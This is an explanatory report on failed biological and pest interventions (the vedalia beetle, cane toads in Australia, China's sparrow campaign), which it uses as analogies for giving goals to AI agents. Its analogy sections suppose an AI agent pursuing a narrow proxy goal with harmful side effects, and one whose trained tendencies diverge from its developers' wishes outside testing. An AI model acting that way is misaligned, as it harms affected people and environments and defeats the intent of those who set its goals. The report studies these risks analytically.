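# Failed Ecosystem Interventions and the Delegation of Environmental Goals to AI

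## Pest control by released species, and goals given to AI agents

Biological control is the use of one living species to reduce another that people consider a pest. In 1762, for example, the French East India Company shipped mynah birds from India to Mauritius to eat locusts, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bug That Saved California*. Biological control is one of a broader group of interventions in which people release, remove or stock a species to achieve a single goal, such as less damage to sugar cane or bigger salmon in a lake. Some of these interventions worked, some failed, and some achieved their goal but did lasting damage to plants and animals that their sponsors had never considered.

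The failures also bear on the newer problem of giving goals to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. A land agency could in principle give such an agent a forest or a river to look after. Whoever writes the instruction will leave things out, as the people who released toads and shrimp did. Whether the resemblance goes deeper is less obvious, and depends partly on which participant in an old pest-control project the AI agent is compared to.

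### How classical biological control works

In classical biological control, people import a pest's natural enemies, usually from the country the pest came from, and release them to live there permanently. Sheppard, Paynter and colleagues (2020) distinguish this from two other methods in *The Application of Classical Biological Control for the Management of Established Invasive Alien Species*. In augmentative control, growers release enemies at critical times for a quick, short-lived effect. In conservation control, farmers manage the land to suit enemies that already live there. Classical control relies on a small founding population that breeds and spreads by itself.

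An insect or plant that reaches a new continent has usually left behind the predators, parasites and diseases that kept it rare at home, so its numbers climb. Classical control imports those enemies. Mark Hoddle writes in *Restoring Balance* (2004) that if a project succeeds, the pest and its enemy both decline to roughly their densities in the pest's home range. Eradication is rarely the aim. Biologists usually call the imported enemy a "biocontrol agent", but this section uses "released species" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

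In Hoddle's outline, a modern programme begins by identifying the pest correctly. Explorers then collect specialised enemies in the pest's home range. In quarantine, scientists rid these enemies of diseases and parasites, and test which other species the enemies will attack. Scientists then breed the enemies in bulk, release them and monitor the result.

*Biological control of invasive species* (Messing and Wright, 2006) describes natural enemies as self-sustaining and self-dispersing, with numbers that generally follow those of the pest, so control can last indefinitely at no further cost. This is much of their appeal, but it also means that a grower who regrets a release can't simply end it the way they could stop spraying, because the population keeps breeding.

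### The vedalia beetle in California

The method became famous through a project to control the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking Australian insect that covers itself in white wax. The insect appeared on acacia trees in Menlo Park, California, around 1868, and by 1886 it was ruining the young orange groves in the south of the state. Growers tried whale oil, steam, cyanide fumigation and gunpowder blasts. According to UC Riverside's history of the project, *Cottony-Cushion Scale*, many abandoned or burned their trees.

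Charles Riley, chief entomologist of the US Department of Agriculture, came to believe that the scale was native to Australia, where it did no harm, and assumed that parasites kept it scarce there. Congress refused to let the department spend money on foreign travel, so Riley and some allies persuaded the State Department to pay $2,000 for an entomologist to represent it at an exposition in Melbourne. They sent Albert Koebele, who sailed in August 1888, mainly to collect a parasitic fly that Frazer Crawford, an entomologist in Adelaide, had found attacking the scale two years earlier.

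On 15 October, Koebele saw a small ladybird, the vedalia beetle (*Rodolia cardinalis*), eating a large scale insect in a garden in North Adelaide. When Riley heard of it, he replied that the fly was probably the better prospect.

Koebele sent both the flies and the beetles on ice by steamship. One shipment arrived in bad condition after a gale threw blocks of ice onto the parcels. In Los Angeles, his colleague Daniel Coquillett put the survivors under a tent enclosing a single infested tree. They numbered about 12,000 flies over the whole project and 129 beetles by late January 1889. Another 385 went to two groves in the nearby San Gabriel valley, bringing the founding stock to 514 beetles. By early April the beetles had killed nearly every scale insect on the tented tree, and Coquillett opened one side of the tent. By 12 June he had distributed 10,555 beetles to 208 growers. J. R. Dobbins,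 who owned 3,200 orchard trees in San Gabriel, gave away tens of thousands more. On 31 July he posted a notice that he had none left, because his orchard had no more scale to feed them. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose in one year from 700 to 2,000 railway carloads. UC Riverside puts the cost of the entire project at less than $5,000.

There is little reason to doubt that the beetle eliminated the scale. The scale vanished grove by grove as the beetles arrived, and much the same had already happened in New Zealand, where the beetle had been introduced by accident and, Koebele reported, cleared nearly the whole Auckland district within about two years. But the fly deserves more credit than it got at the time. It became the dominant enemy of the scale along the California coast, and later research suggested that it could have saved the groves of 1890 on its own. Riley's preference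 for the fly was reasonable, and he had no way of knowing which of the two insects would prevail.

The beetle had almost nothing to eat except scale insects, and this matters as much for later cases as its effect on the pest. By the autumn of 1889, according to Smithsonian magazine, growers were struggling to keep enough scale insects alive to feed the beetles, which ate each other and their own larvae when hungry. *Shifting paradigms in the history of classical biological control* (Heimpel and Cock, 2017) distinguishes two idealised types of natural enemy. A "search-and-destroy" specialist depends so closely on its prey that its own numbers fall once it has done its job, so effectiveness and safety tend to go together. A "lying-in-wait" generalist lives on other food while the pest is scarce, which helps it respond when the pest appears but also makes it a danger to the other species it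 eats.

Smithsonian magazine says that the beetles had no negative side effects at the Wolfskill ranch, where Coquillett had his tent. That report alone is weak evidence because, as Heimpel and Cock observe, people in the field seldom considered risks to native species before the 1980s. The beetle's narrow diet is a better reason to believe it. But according to Mills (1990), in *Biological Control, a Century of Pest Management*, a narrow diet became a strict requirement only later, so the project was safe partly because Koebele happened to find an insect that had one.

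The success led more than fifty countries to import the vedalia beetle against the same scale, most of them with good results. California sent an expert back to Australia for more insects, and the California State Board of Horticulture published his account of the trip in its *Report on Parasites and Predaceous Insects* (1892). In *Classical Biological Control of Arthropods in the 21st Century*, Hoddle describes a "ladybird fantasy" in which people came to see ladybirds as silver bullets for farm pests, but Koebele never repeated his success. According to *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control*, 1,764 of 2,384 attempts before and since to control insects and mites with imported enemies failed. The method still kept a reputation as risk-free for most of the 20th century, according to *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025) in the magazine Undark.

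The vedalia beetle is not to blame for every bad release that followed, since planters had taken mongooses to Jamaica in 1872 and to Hawaii in 1883 to kill rats, years before Koebele sailed. The beetle's success gave later releases official backing and a famous example. That example was easy to misread as proof that introducing a pest's natural enemies helps farmers, when it had shown this only for one enemy with an unusually narrow diet.

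### Effects on the rest of the food web

A food web is the network of feeding relations among the species in a place. The host range of a released species is the set of species in that web that it can feed or breed on. An invented case shows how the other terms are related.

Growers on an island release a wasp that lays its eggs in the caterpillars stripping their apple trees. The wasp also lays eggs in the caterpillars of a native moth, so its host range includes both species, and the moth declines. This is a non-target effect, meaning harm to a species the intervention was not aimed at, and it is direct because the wasp itself kills the caterpillars. A small bird that fed the moth's caterpillars to its chicks then becomes rare. This effect is indirect because the wasp harms the bird only by reducing its food. With fewer birds, leaf-eating beetles multiply and strip a native shrub. The growers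 judge the release a complete success because they are counting only the caterpillars on their apple trees.

The last part of that story, from bird to beetle to shrub, is a trophic cascade, a chain of changes that passes through several levels of a food web after one level is altered. Ecologists disagree about how broadly to use the term. *What is a Trophic Cascade?* (Ripple et al., 2016) proposes restricting it to effects that start with predators and move down the food web. Older, broader definitions suit this history, in which people have added or removed species at almost every level.

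A narrow host range protects against direct harm better than against indirect harm. Heimpel and Cock describe highly specialised flies that scientists released in the United States against spotted knapweed, an invasive plant. The flies became very numerous but did little to the knapweed for decades. They gave the animals that ate them a large new supply of food, which in turn disturbed other species. Partial control carries a similar risk in the island example. If the wasp only slightly reduces the apple pest's numbers, the wasp stays abundant and keeps attacking the moth year after year.

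### Goals that nobody can write out in full

AI researchers would call the apple growers optimizers, meaning people, organisations or machines that search for the actions that score highest on a given objective. The growers' objective was a low caterpillar count. This was a proxy, a measurable quantity pursued in place of what is really wanted, which here was a decent living on an island they would still like to live on. The losses of moth, bird and shrub were side effects, which are changes that come from pursuing a goal but are not part of it.

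If the score leaves out the moth, an optimizer can harm it without being hostile to it. This omission matters more the harder the optimizer searches. Growers who try three sprays and keep the best one will leave most of the island as it was, but an optimizer that can compare thousands of possible interventions is more likely to find one that scores well in a way nobody thought to forbid.

A stewardship goal is an open-ended instruction to look after an environment, such as "restore this river valley". It is the obvious remedy because it asks for what people really want, but nobody can write a complete list of what that includes.

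In classical biological control, "restore" fairly clearly means bringing back a community like the one that existed before the pest arrived. But a valley with a dam, three centuries of farming and dozens of introduced plants could be returned to many earlier states, and residents will prefer different ones. Even if they agree on a date, parts of the goal conflict. Trees along the bank shade the water for fish but take over meadow that some birds need, so whoever writes the instruction would have to specify how much shade is worth how much meadow, in wet years and dry ones. They would also have to account for connections that nobody has discovered. For example, the island growers could not have written "protect the moth, because the bird needs it" if no one had ever watched the bird feed its chicks.

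The list also changes as people's attitudes change. Heimpel and Cock note that tests on insects meant for weed control long focused on keeping crops safe, and gave native plants more weight only after attitudes had shifted in the 1990s. Messing and Wright give an earlier example from Hawaii, where entomologists released a Guatemalan wasp in 1934 against a weevil that damaged peppers. The entomologists probably thought about little besides vegetables. The wasp went on to attack moths, fruit flies and other parasitic wasps. It also kills an insect that Hawaii uses to control weeds, so it has harmed pest control as well.

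A longer list of requirements still helps because each addition removes one way of going wrong, though it is usually another proxy with gaps of its own. Formal results on incomplete goals describe the remaining danger more precisely. In practice, people who give someone a stewardship goal have always trusted them to handle what the list leaves out. A good river manager fills the gaps with background knowledge, notices when a neighbour is upset, and calls before doing anything drastic.

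### Two ways to compare an intervention with an AI agent

An ecosystem intervention can stand for delegation to an AI in two ways, and they put the AI agent in different places.

In one comparison, the government agency is the optimizer. A department of agriculture has a narrow target, searches for the action that best achieves it, and acts. The released species is only the means, like a chemical or a dam. An AI agent told to reduce a pest would have the department's role, and we should worry about what its target omits and how vigorously it pursues that target. This comparison also covers interventions that don't involve releasing a species, such as a campaign to kill one.

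In the other comparison, the released species is the delegate, and the AI agent corresponds to it. Sponsors release a beetle to do a job, but it keeps the habits natural selection gave it, which tended to produce more beetles, whether or not they serve the sponsors' purpose. The worry is that training has likewise given the AI agent tendencies that matched its developers' wishes in testing but will differ from them elsewhere. If so, even a perfectly worded target would be no protection.

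The vedalia release succeeded, so it does not show which comparison is better. The growers' target was narrow, but the most effective action happened to be harmless. The beetle's appetite matched the growers' interests until the scale insects ran out, and then the beetles starved instead of eating something else. Failures are more informative. If the first comparison is better, the harm should trace back to what the sponsors left out of their target, and a wider target should have led them to act differently. If the second is better, the harm should trace back to the habits of the released species, and even sponsors with much better intentions would have faced it. Some cases may fit both comparisons, or neither.

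The first comparison needs care, because after the event anyone can describe any harm as something the goal left out. It is useful only when one can say what the sponsors knew, or could have found out, and how a different goal would have changed their decision. The following sections test both comparisons in a similar way.

The cases in this report are unrepresentative because they were chosen for having failed. They can show how an intervention goes wrong and which warnings were available beforehand, but estimating how often interventions fail requires other evidence. Heimpel and Cock count 283 insect pests and weeds that imported insects have partly or completely controlled, against ten introductions with well-documented harm to native species. The cane toad and the predatory snail described later are both among the ten.

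## Cane toads in Australia, 1935 to the present

Queensland farmers have grown sugar cane commercially since the 1860s. By the 1880s they were suffering serious losses from white grubs, the larvae of native beetles, which kill the cane by eating its roots. Under pressure from growers, the Queensland government set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900. Its entomologists tried insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and new ways of cultivating the land, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. Some methods showed promise but cost too much or were hard to obtain.

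In 1935 the bureau turned to the cane toad (*Rhinella marina*, or *Bufo marinus* in older work), a large poisonous toad from Central and South America. Biological control was in favour because an imported moth had recently cleared much of Queensland's prickly-pear cactus. The toad did little for the sugar industry. It has since spread across northern Australia, killing many of the large predators that try to eat it.

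### The evidence from Puerto Rico

The case for the toad came mostly from Puerto Rico, where people had introduced it in the early 1920s to control the island's white grubs. In 1934 the entomologist George Wolcott reported in *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico* that the toad had made the grubs, once a major pest, comparatively rare in less than ten years. The most obvious sign, he wrote, was that growers on the south coast could now leave cut cane to regrow from its old roots, which the grubs used to destroy.

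In 1931 Raquel Dexter collected 300 toads from 18 places in the cane-growing lowlands and examined their stomachs. Scarab beetles, the family that white grubs belong to, made up 43.3% of the food by bulk, as Wolcott recounts in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now*. Some were harmless species, but those whose grubs attacked cane made up over a quarter of the food. The toads had also eaten millipedes, weevils and a wasp that parasitises beetle grubs.

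This shows that toads ate the beetles, but not that they ate enough to cause the decline. Wolcott relied on what growers saw in their fields and had no similar fields without toads for comparison. In 1984 W. J. Freeland argued that extreme wet and dry seasons between 1930 and 1936 had reduced the beetle population instead. González-Orellana, in *Of Toads and May beetles*, considers the data too limited to say whether the toads controlled the beetles.

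The toads probably caused some of the beetles' decline in Puerto Rico. Wolcott, in *Biological Control of the Pustule Scale in Puerto Rico*, notes that beetles living only in the mountains, where it was too cold for toads, did not decline. He also says that control in the cane fields was total for 12 or 15 years, which a few years of odd weather are unlikely to explain. Control failed once the toads had eaten most of their prey. Millions of toads starved, the insects began to multiply again, and growers needed chemical insecticides. The Australians who admired the Puerto Rican result in the 1930s saw it before this failure.

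### From Honolulu to Gordonvale

Dexter presented her findings in 1932 at an international congress of sugar technologists in Puerto Rico. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist who worked for Hawaii's sugar planters, was so impressed that he took toads home to Honolulu. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau also attended and reported favourably on the toads.

On the night of 1 June 1935, the Queensland entomologist Reginald Mungomery drove around the suburbs of Honolulu with Pemberton and a colleague, picking toads off lawns. They caught 51 males and 51 females, according to Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad*. All but one survived the voyage to the bureau's Meringa station, near Gordonvale in north Queensland, arriving on 22 June. Mungomery's junior, James Buzacott, had built them a pen with a pond, and within ten days the toads had laid eggs in it. On 19 August, Mungomery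 and Buzacott released 2,400 young toads into the Little Mulgrave river and other sites nearby.

Only eight weeks had passed since the toads arrived. PestSmart quotes the historian Peter Griggs, who found no evidence that the bureau had tested whether the toads ate cane beetles. No one formally assessed the risk to other animals either. Dexter's work could not replace a test on the Queensland beetles, which were different species with different habits.

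### Why the toads did not control the beetles

The toads could not reach the grubs underground, so the plan was for them to eat the adult beetles. In Puerto Rico the adults reportedly fed in trees at night and returned to the soil each morning, which exposed them to toads twice a day. But the greyback beetle, north Queensland's worst cane pest, spends about 14 days in the trees after emerging from the soil and before coming down to lay eggs, so toads have little chance to catch it during that time.

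*TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012) describes a 1935 article in the Rockhampton *Morning Bulletin*, a Queensland newspaper. The article concluded that whether the toad would control the beetle depended on how long the beetle was within reach on the ground, and that only further observation could determine this, once the toad had "established itself in numbers". By then it would be too late to reverse the introduction.

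The scientists knew that the beetles had to land to lay their eggs and hoped that the toads would catch them then. Cane Toads in Oz's *Debunking myths about cane toad impact* gives this account and rejects the story, often told, that they had forgotten beetles can fly. Their hypothesis was reasonable, but they released the toads without testing it.

In 1947 Bell, by then the bureau's director, conceded that the toad had not been much use against cane beetles, though he credited it with success against another cane pest, the beetle borer. Decades passed before anyone properly evaluated the toad's effect on the crop. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the release. They suggest that the toads may have helped the beetles by eating ants and poisoning large lizards that preyed on the beetles. Cane-eating rats, which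 can eat toads safely, probably became more common.

This result suggests that any benefit to growers was too small to notice, or that other losses cancelled it out. It doesn't show that toads ate few beetles, because sugar production depends on many things besides grubs. Growers now control the beetles with chemical pesticides, according to the National Museum of Australia.

### Froggatt's warning and the reversed ban

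In September 1935, while passing through Sydney on his way home, Pemberton praised the release to his friend Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales. Froggatt was alarmed and published a paper warning that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus", since it ate almost anything, bred all year and had no enemies. He also persuaded the federal Department of Health to ban further releases. PestSmart dates the ban to December 1935, but Miller quotes a Sydney newspaper report from 29 November about growers' protests against it.

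Few other scientists opposed the toad, and none did so publicly, according to Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*, an opinion article by Nigel Turvey. Australia's national research council, the sugar industry and the Queensland government had endorsed it. Eminent colleagues dismissed Froggatt's fears as "radical and biologically impossible apprehensions" and accused him of "an incurable bias".

The bureau complained about the ban to Frank Bulcock, Queensland's agriculture minister. Bulcock went to the state premier, William Forgan Smith, who pressed Prime Minister Joseph Lyons. Newspapers in Brisbane and Sydney also supported releasing the toads. Lyons overruled the health department, and the releases resumed in September 1936, with thousands of young toads going onto farms around the Little Mulgrave.

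Lifting the ban may have mattered less than it seems. The ban applied only to new releases, and thousands of young toads were already loose around Gordonvale and Innisfail when it began. A female toad can lay 5,000 to 10,000 eggs at a time. The later releases across the cane districts must have sped up the spread, but a permanent ban might only have delayed it.

### What evidence could have settled the dispute

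Supporters of the toad often said, correctly, that there was no evidence it would do harm, but hardly anyone had looked for any.

The easier question was whether the toad would help the cane. The bureau could have put toads in a pen with greyback beetles to see whether they ate them. A better test would have been to fence off several plots of infested cane, put toads in half of them and count the grubs in the roots after the next egg-laying season. This might have taken a year or two, but growers had already put up with the grubs for fifty years. Even someone who cared only about sugar had good reason to run these tests, so the narrowness of the bureau's goal doesn't fully explain the failure.

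Harm to wildlife was harder to test for, because someone first had to think of the right danger. Froggatt expected the toads to eat the eggs and chicks of ground-nesting birds. Toads now share their range with 80 such species, and *How many of Australia's ground-nesting birds are likely to be at risk* concludes that the available data suggest minimal impact. However, BlueSci's *Something to Declare* says that in some areas toads cause rainbow bee-eaters, which nest in the ground, to produce a third fewer fledglings.

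The greater danger was to animals that ate the toads. Sometime before 1947, the agriculture department caged toads with hens for long periods and concluded that the toads would not harm poultry. The same test with a large lizard instead of hens would probably have revealed the problem quickly. People knew that the toads had poison glands, but Turvey writes that nobody understood what the poison would do to native animals.

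Wanting to protect wildlife, as Froggatt did, would not have been enough to identify the main harm. His case for caution was still sound, because it rested on the toad's fast breeding and lack of known enemies in Australia. These made a mistake very hard to reverse, whatever form the damage took.

### Poisoned predators and the animals they ate

Australia has no native toads, so many of its predators had no evolved defence against toad poison. The cane toad is poisonous at every stage from egg to adult, and almost anything that eats one dies quickly of heart failure, according to Molloy and Henderson's *Science of Cane Toad Invasion and Control* (2006). Shine's *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia* identifies poisoning as the main way toads harm native animals. Competition with native frogs matters much less, and frog numbers do not seem to fall when toads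 arrive.

The first survey of the toads' impact on wildlife appeared in 1975, forty years after the release, so Queensland has few useful figures on wildlife from before the toads. The best figures come from further west, where biologists could count animals before the toads arrived.

Goannas, or monitor lizards, were among the worst affected. In *Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community*, Doody, Rhind and colleagues report that three species at two sites in tropical Australia each declined by 71% to 97% over the first seven years of the study. When the team repeated the surveys 12 years after the toads arrived, none of the species had recovered, and the team could not find two of them in 630 km of river surveys.

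The loss of the goannas set off a trophic cascade. Several of their prey became more common, including smaller lizards, snakes, turtles and birds. By the 12-year survey, one small lizard had increased by about 500%, while a snake that had also benefited early on showed little further change. Biologists describe further steps, in which the extra snakes and lizards eat more frogs, insects multiply and plants suffer. The counts support the initial increase in prey much better than these later steps.

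The northern quoll, a medium-sized carnivorous marsupial, was already declining in parts of northern Australia before toads arrived, possibly because of fire, disease or feral cats. To separate the effect of toads from these causes, Doody, McHenry and colleagues ran motion-triggered cameras in two gorges in Western Australia for five years, starting two years before toads reached them (*Impacts of invasive cane toads on an Endangered marsupial predator*, 2021). The table gives the average number of detections per 100 nights of camera use.

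| Animal | Gorge | Before toads | After toads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern quoll | El Questro | 2.71 | 0.81 |
| Northern quoll | Emma | 1.39 | 0 |
| Rock rat | El Questro | 19.26 | 8.46 |
| Rock rat | Emma | 10.58 | 6.55 |
| Ningbing false antechinus (a small marsupial) | Emma | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Scaly-tailed possum | Emma | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The 70% fall at El Questro, if anything, understates the decline, because the "after" period includes a season in which toads arrived only near the end. One camera there photographed at least 16 different quolls between late June 2012 and 15 January 2013. It recorded its first toad on 20 January, and no more quolls before the team collected the camera that April.

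The biologists had expected rock rats and false antechinuses to increase, since quolls eat both. Both prey species declined instead, so losing a predator doesn't always produce the cascade that a food web diagram would suggest. Numbers of the mainly herbivorous possum hardly changed, which counts against a general decline of wildlife in the gorge. Disease is another possible explanation for the loss of the quolls, but the timing points strongly to toads.

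Cane toads kill freshwater crocodiles mostly in the late dry season, when rivers shrink to isolated pools and hungry crocodiles crowd together where toads come for water. Scimex's *Training crocodiles to stop eating cane toads can save their lives* describes large numbers of deaths within a few months. Toads can also benefit crocodiles indirectly by killing the goannas that prey on them. Crocodiles are among the prey species that increased in some places after the goannas disappeared.

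### Which species recovered

No native species is known to have gone extinct because of cane toads, and many were never in much danger. Keelback snakes, whose ancestors lived alongside toads in Asia, eat cane toads without harm, as do native rodents and many birds. Barramundi, some frogs and small marsupials called planigales fall ill after eating a toad and quickly learn to avoid them.

Species that cannot learn in this way may still evolve. Red-bellied blacksnakes that avoid toads or resist their poison are more likely to survive an invasion, and they pass these traits on to their young. Cane Toads in Oz also reports that quolls in Queensland are recovering and have an inherited tendency not to eat toads. The lace monitor, a large goanna of the east coast, is common at many sites that toads colonised long ago. Numbers of its relative, the yellow-spotted monitor, fell by more than 90%, and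 the species is still rare wherever there are toads, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*.

These recoveries are real, but without early counts nobody can say whether the Queensland populations are back to their old size. They also take decades, and they come too late for populations that have already died out locally. Doody and colleagues think the lost goannas will return only if survivors elsewhere evolve resistance or avoidance and then spread back.

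### Training predators to avoid toads

Western Australia declared the cane toad vermin in 1950, but there was no serious national programme to control it until the 1980s. In the 1990s, scientists in a secure laboratory studied Venezuelan viruses that killed up to 100% of cane toad tadpoles. The viruses also killed frogs of an Australian species in a test, so the researchers recommended against using them.

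With no prospect of eliminating the toads, some biologists have focused on keeping predators alive when toads first arrive. They use conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal that gets sick after eating something learns to avoid it. The toads that lead an invasion are large adults, and a goanna that eats one usually dies before it can learn to avoid them. A small toad contains less poison and only makes the goanna ill.

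Georgia Ward-Fear of Macquarie University and her colleagues first tried this on individual radio-tagged goannas, and the trained lizards survived much better than the others. In a larger trial in the Fitzroy Valley in Western Australia, they released thousands of toad eggs, tadpoles and juveniles into water bodies just ahead of the invasion. They monitored the goannas with cameras and sardine-tin baits, and published the results in 2024. Molloy (2024) reports in *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads* that goanna numbers fell by up to 94% at sites without these "teacher toads". At the treated sites, goanna numbers at the end of the study were between 35% and 140% of pre-invasion levels.

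That is a large difference, though a population at 35% has still lost almost two-thirds of its animals. The method makes sense only where toads are about to arrive anyway. If it works, it should need little upkeep, because the invading toads soon breed and their young can train later generations of goannas. Ward-Fear does not think it practical across all of tropical Australia, but hopes that goannas from protected pockets will repopulate the surrounding areas.

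The team used dead toads as bait for freshwater crocodiles. Between 2019 and 2022, the team and Bunuba Indigenous rangers set out more than 2,000 baits across four gorge systems in the Kimberley, in northern Western Australia. They removed the poisonous parts of each toad, injected the body with a chemical that causes nausea, and put out plain chicken for comparison. The rangers noticed that crocodiles took the toads for the first three days, then began sniffing them first, and by the last day were eating mostly chicken.

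The baiting prevented all crocodile deaths in areas that toads were just reaching, and cut deaths by 95% where toads had been present for a couple of years, according to Scimex. The benefit continued in later years. The comparison with unbaited sites makes this good evidence that baiting saves crocodiles in the short run. It is less certain how well it protects whole populations over decades.

### A barrier for the Pilbara

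The toads are now approaching the Pilbara, a region of Western Australia south of the Kimberley. Without action, they could colonise up to 75% of it within three decades and put 25 native species at risk of serious decline, according to a Curtin University study described in *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara* (Thomas, 2025). The study's lead author, Judy Dunlop, says in Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* that eradicating the toads afterwards would be virtually impossible and would cost billions of dollars.

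To get there, they have to pass through a dry coastal corridor south of Broome, where the Great Sandy Desert meets the ocean. Toads advance in the wet season but need water to survive the dry months, and the only water in the corridor is at cattle watering points. The plan is to replace open dams along about 150 km of the corridor with concrete tanks and troughs that toads can't get into. Toads that enter this zone in the wet season should then die during the following dry season.

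The sea already keeps toads off Groote Eylandt and the Tiwi Islands, which remain refuges for quolls. A barrier on land would be less secure, since a few leaking tanks or an unusually wet year could let some toads through. It is still attractive because it doesn't require releasing another species, and people could go back to using dams if it failed.

A federal Senate inquiry recommended the cane toad break zone in 2019, and the state government later agreed to pay for the first phase, according to WA Government's *Bold bid to stop southward advance of cane toads to the Pilbara*. Karajarri and Nyangumarta rangers will set it up with Rangelands NRM, a land management organisation. 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (4 November 2026) reports that the project now has its final funding and approval. AAP's *Cane toad break zone to stop notorious pest march in WA* reports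 that toads are projected to reach the zone in the 2027/28 wet season, which leaves about a year to finish the work.

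## China's campaign against sparrows, 1958 to 1960

China's leaders tried to protect crops by getting rid of sparrows. The campaign peaked in 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to collectivise farming and speed up industry. A famine followed from 1959 to 1961, killing an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people. The campaign probably made the famine worse, but how much is uncertain.

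### How sparrows joined the four pests

A public health drive in 1952 targeted flies, mosquitoes, rats, fleas and lice, but not sparrows. In November 1955, Mao and fifteen regional party secretaries agreed on a seventeen-point plan for farming. According to Geng Jin's (2023) history of campaigns against sparrows around the world, *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動*, one point called for China to nearly eliminate rats, sparrows, flies and mosquitoes within seven years. The plan left out crows pending further study.

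The other three pests spread disease. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Campaigning for Extinction* that sparrows were included because they ate grain, and that farmers had complained to Mao about them. The same plan set high targets for grain harvests, and local officials who struggled to introduce a second rice crop each year often blamed the birds. Staff in Changsha wrote in 1954 that sparrows had damaged 35% of the ears in an early crop. Geng thinks such complaints were exaggerated.

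### What the biologists warned

While the plan was still in draft, an agriculture ministry official asked the ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin for advice. Zheng replied that there was little Chinese research on sparrows. He said that they did harm at harvest time but were useful when they fed insects to their young, so the aim should be to prevent the damage rather than eliminate the bird. The ministry did not take this advice, according to China in Perspective (2015).

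At first, Zheng went along with the campaign in public. On 8 January 1956 he published a guide to killing sparrows in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and wrote that over a whole year the birds did far more harm than good. Around that time, young people in one county in Shaanxi killed more than 77,000 sparrows in two days.

Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected more firmly. He said that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered insect outbreaks and then had to import sparrows. Zhu also pointed to American and Australian cities that had imported sparrows to control pests, and he asked for more research before anyone decided whether the birds did more harm than good.

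Zhu's request for research was a stronger part of his case than the foreign examples, which were less one-sided than in his account. Americans imported sparrows from the 1850s to eat caterpillars, but in 1889 the US Department of Agriculture recommended exterminating them, partly because of what its staff found in the birds' stomachs.

Chinese zoologists argued about sparrows at a meeting in Qingdao in the autumn of 1956. Many preferred not to speak because the campaign was Mao's policy. Zheng said that people should not exterminate sparrows, and the delegates agreed that too little was known about them. He and his colleagues then collected 848 sparrows from orchards at Changli and farmland near Beijing, and measured their stomach contents through the year. *История печально знаменитой компании по уничтожению воробьёв в Китае* (Shergalin, 2015), a Russian history of the campaign, reprints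 their findings from a biography of Zheng. In winter the birds ate mostly weed seeds. In the breeding season they ate many insects, which made up as much as 95% of the nestlings' diet. They damaged crops in July and August, then lived on weed seeds and grain left in the fields.

The team published these results in 1957. A revised draft of the farming plan that year allowed people to spare sparrows in cities and forests but kept the birds on the list of pests.

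### A ledger for one sparrow

The case for killing sparrows rested on a simple calculation. Chinese press reports cited an Academy experiment in which a sparrow ate about three *sheng* of grain a year (three litres, or roughly 2 kg). Multiplied by the number of sparrows in China, that amount looked like an enormous loss.

The missing entry is the grain a sparrow saves by eating insects. Nobody had measured it, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a pair raises eight nestlings a year, or four per adult, and each nestling eats 750 insects. If a third of these are crop pests, each adult removes 1,000 pests a year by feeding its young. If each pest would have destroyed 3 g of grain, each adult saves 3 kg a year.

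| Illustrative ledger, per sparrow per year | Counting only grain eaten | Counting insects as well |
|---|---|---|
| Grain the sparrow eats | −2 kg | −2 kg |
| Grain saved from insects | left out | +3 kg |
| Sparrow's effect on the harvest | −2 kg | +1 kg |
| Effect of killing the sparrow | +2 kg | −1 kg |

On these numbers, a planner who counts only the grain sparrows eat expects killing a million of them to add 2,000 tonnes to the harvest, but it reduces the harvest by 1,000 tonnes. The result depends heavily on how much grain each pest destroys. If each destroys 1 g instead of 3 g, a sparrow saves only 1 kg of grain, and killing it increases the harvest. At 2 g, killing sparrows has no net effect on the harvest.

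Counting all the grain sparrows eat also overstates the harm they do, because some of it is waste left in the stubble that no farmer would have harvested. The insects they eat would otherwise breed, so killing nearly all the sparrows can cause much more crop loss per bird than killing a few.

The campaign treated dead sparrows as a proxy for grain, which makes it different from the cane toad case. The planners didn't need to care about wildlife to see the problem, because what they left out affected the grain supply they wanted to increase.

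### How people killed the sparrows

Mao called for eliminating sparrows at several meetings between March and May 1958, and said that even five-year-olds should take part. Local governments formed teams to organise the work. People tore down nests, smashed eggs, set out nets and poisoned bait, and shot at birds with slingshots. They also beat gongs, drums and pots to keep the sparrows from landing until the birds fell from exhaustion.

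The noise worked only if everyone made it at once, because otherwise the birds flew somewhere quieter. In Shanghai, a citywide command gave the order at five in the morning on 27 April 1958, and people posted on rooftops, in trees, along roads and in fields began drumming and waving red flags. The city reported destroying 251,624 sparrows and eggs, and 110,621 nests. In Beijing, more than 2,000 Academy scientists and staff joined the drive, including Zheng, who directed others and chased birds himself.

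A man from Sichuan remembered the campaign as fun. His whole school went out with ladders and gongs, and the pupils knew only that sparrows ate grain.

Accounts of the campaign often say that people killed two billion sparrows. Local officials had good reason to exaggerate, and researchers are very sceptical of the official totals, according to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), which reports an interview with Shaoda Wang, one of Frank's co-authors.

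### The reversal of March 1960

In 1959, rural areas reported more insect outbreaks, and insects stripped the leaves from trees in many large cities. On 27 November, the Academy sent Mao a report on the costs and benefits of sparrows, with data on their diet and findings from abroad. The Academy drew cautious conclusions, writing that scientists disagreed and that a sparrow's value depended on the place and season. It also noted that some cities had ignored the 1957 exemption.

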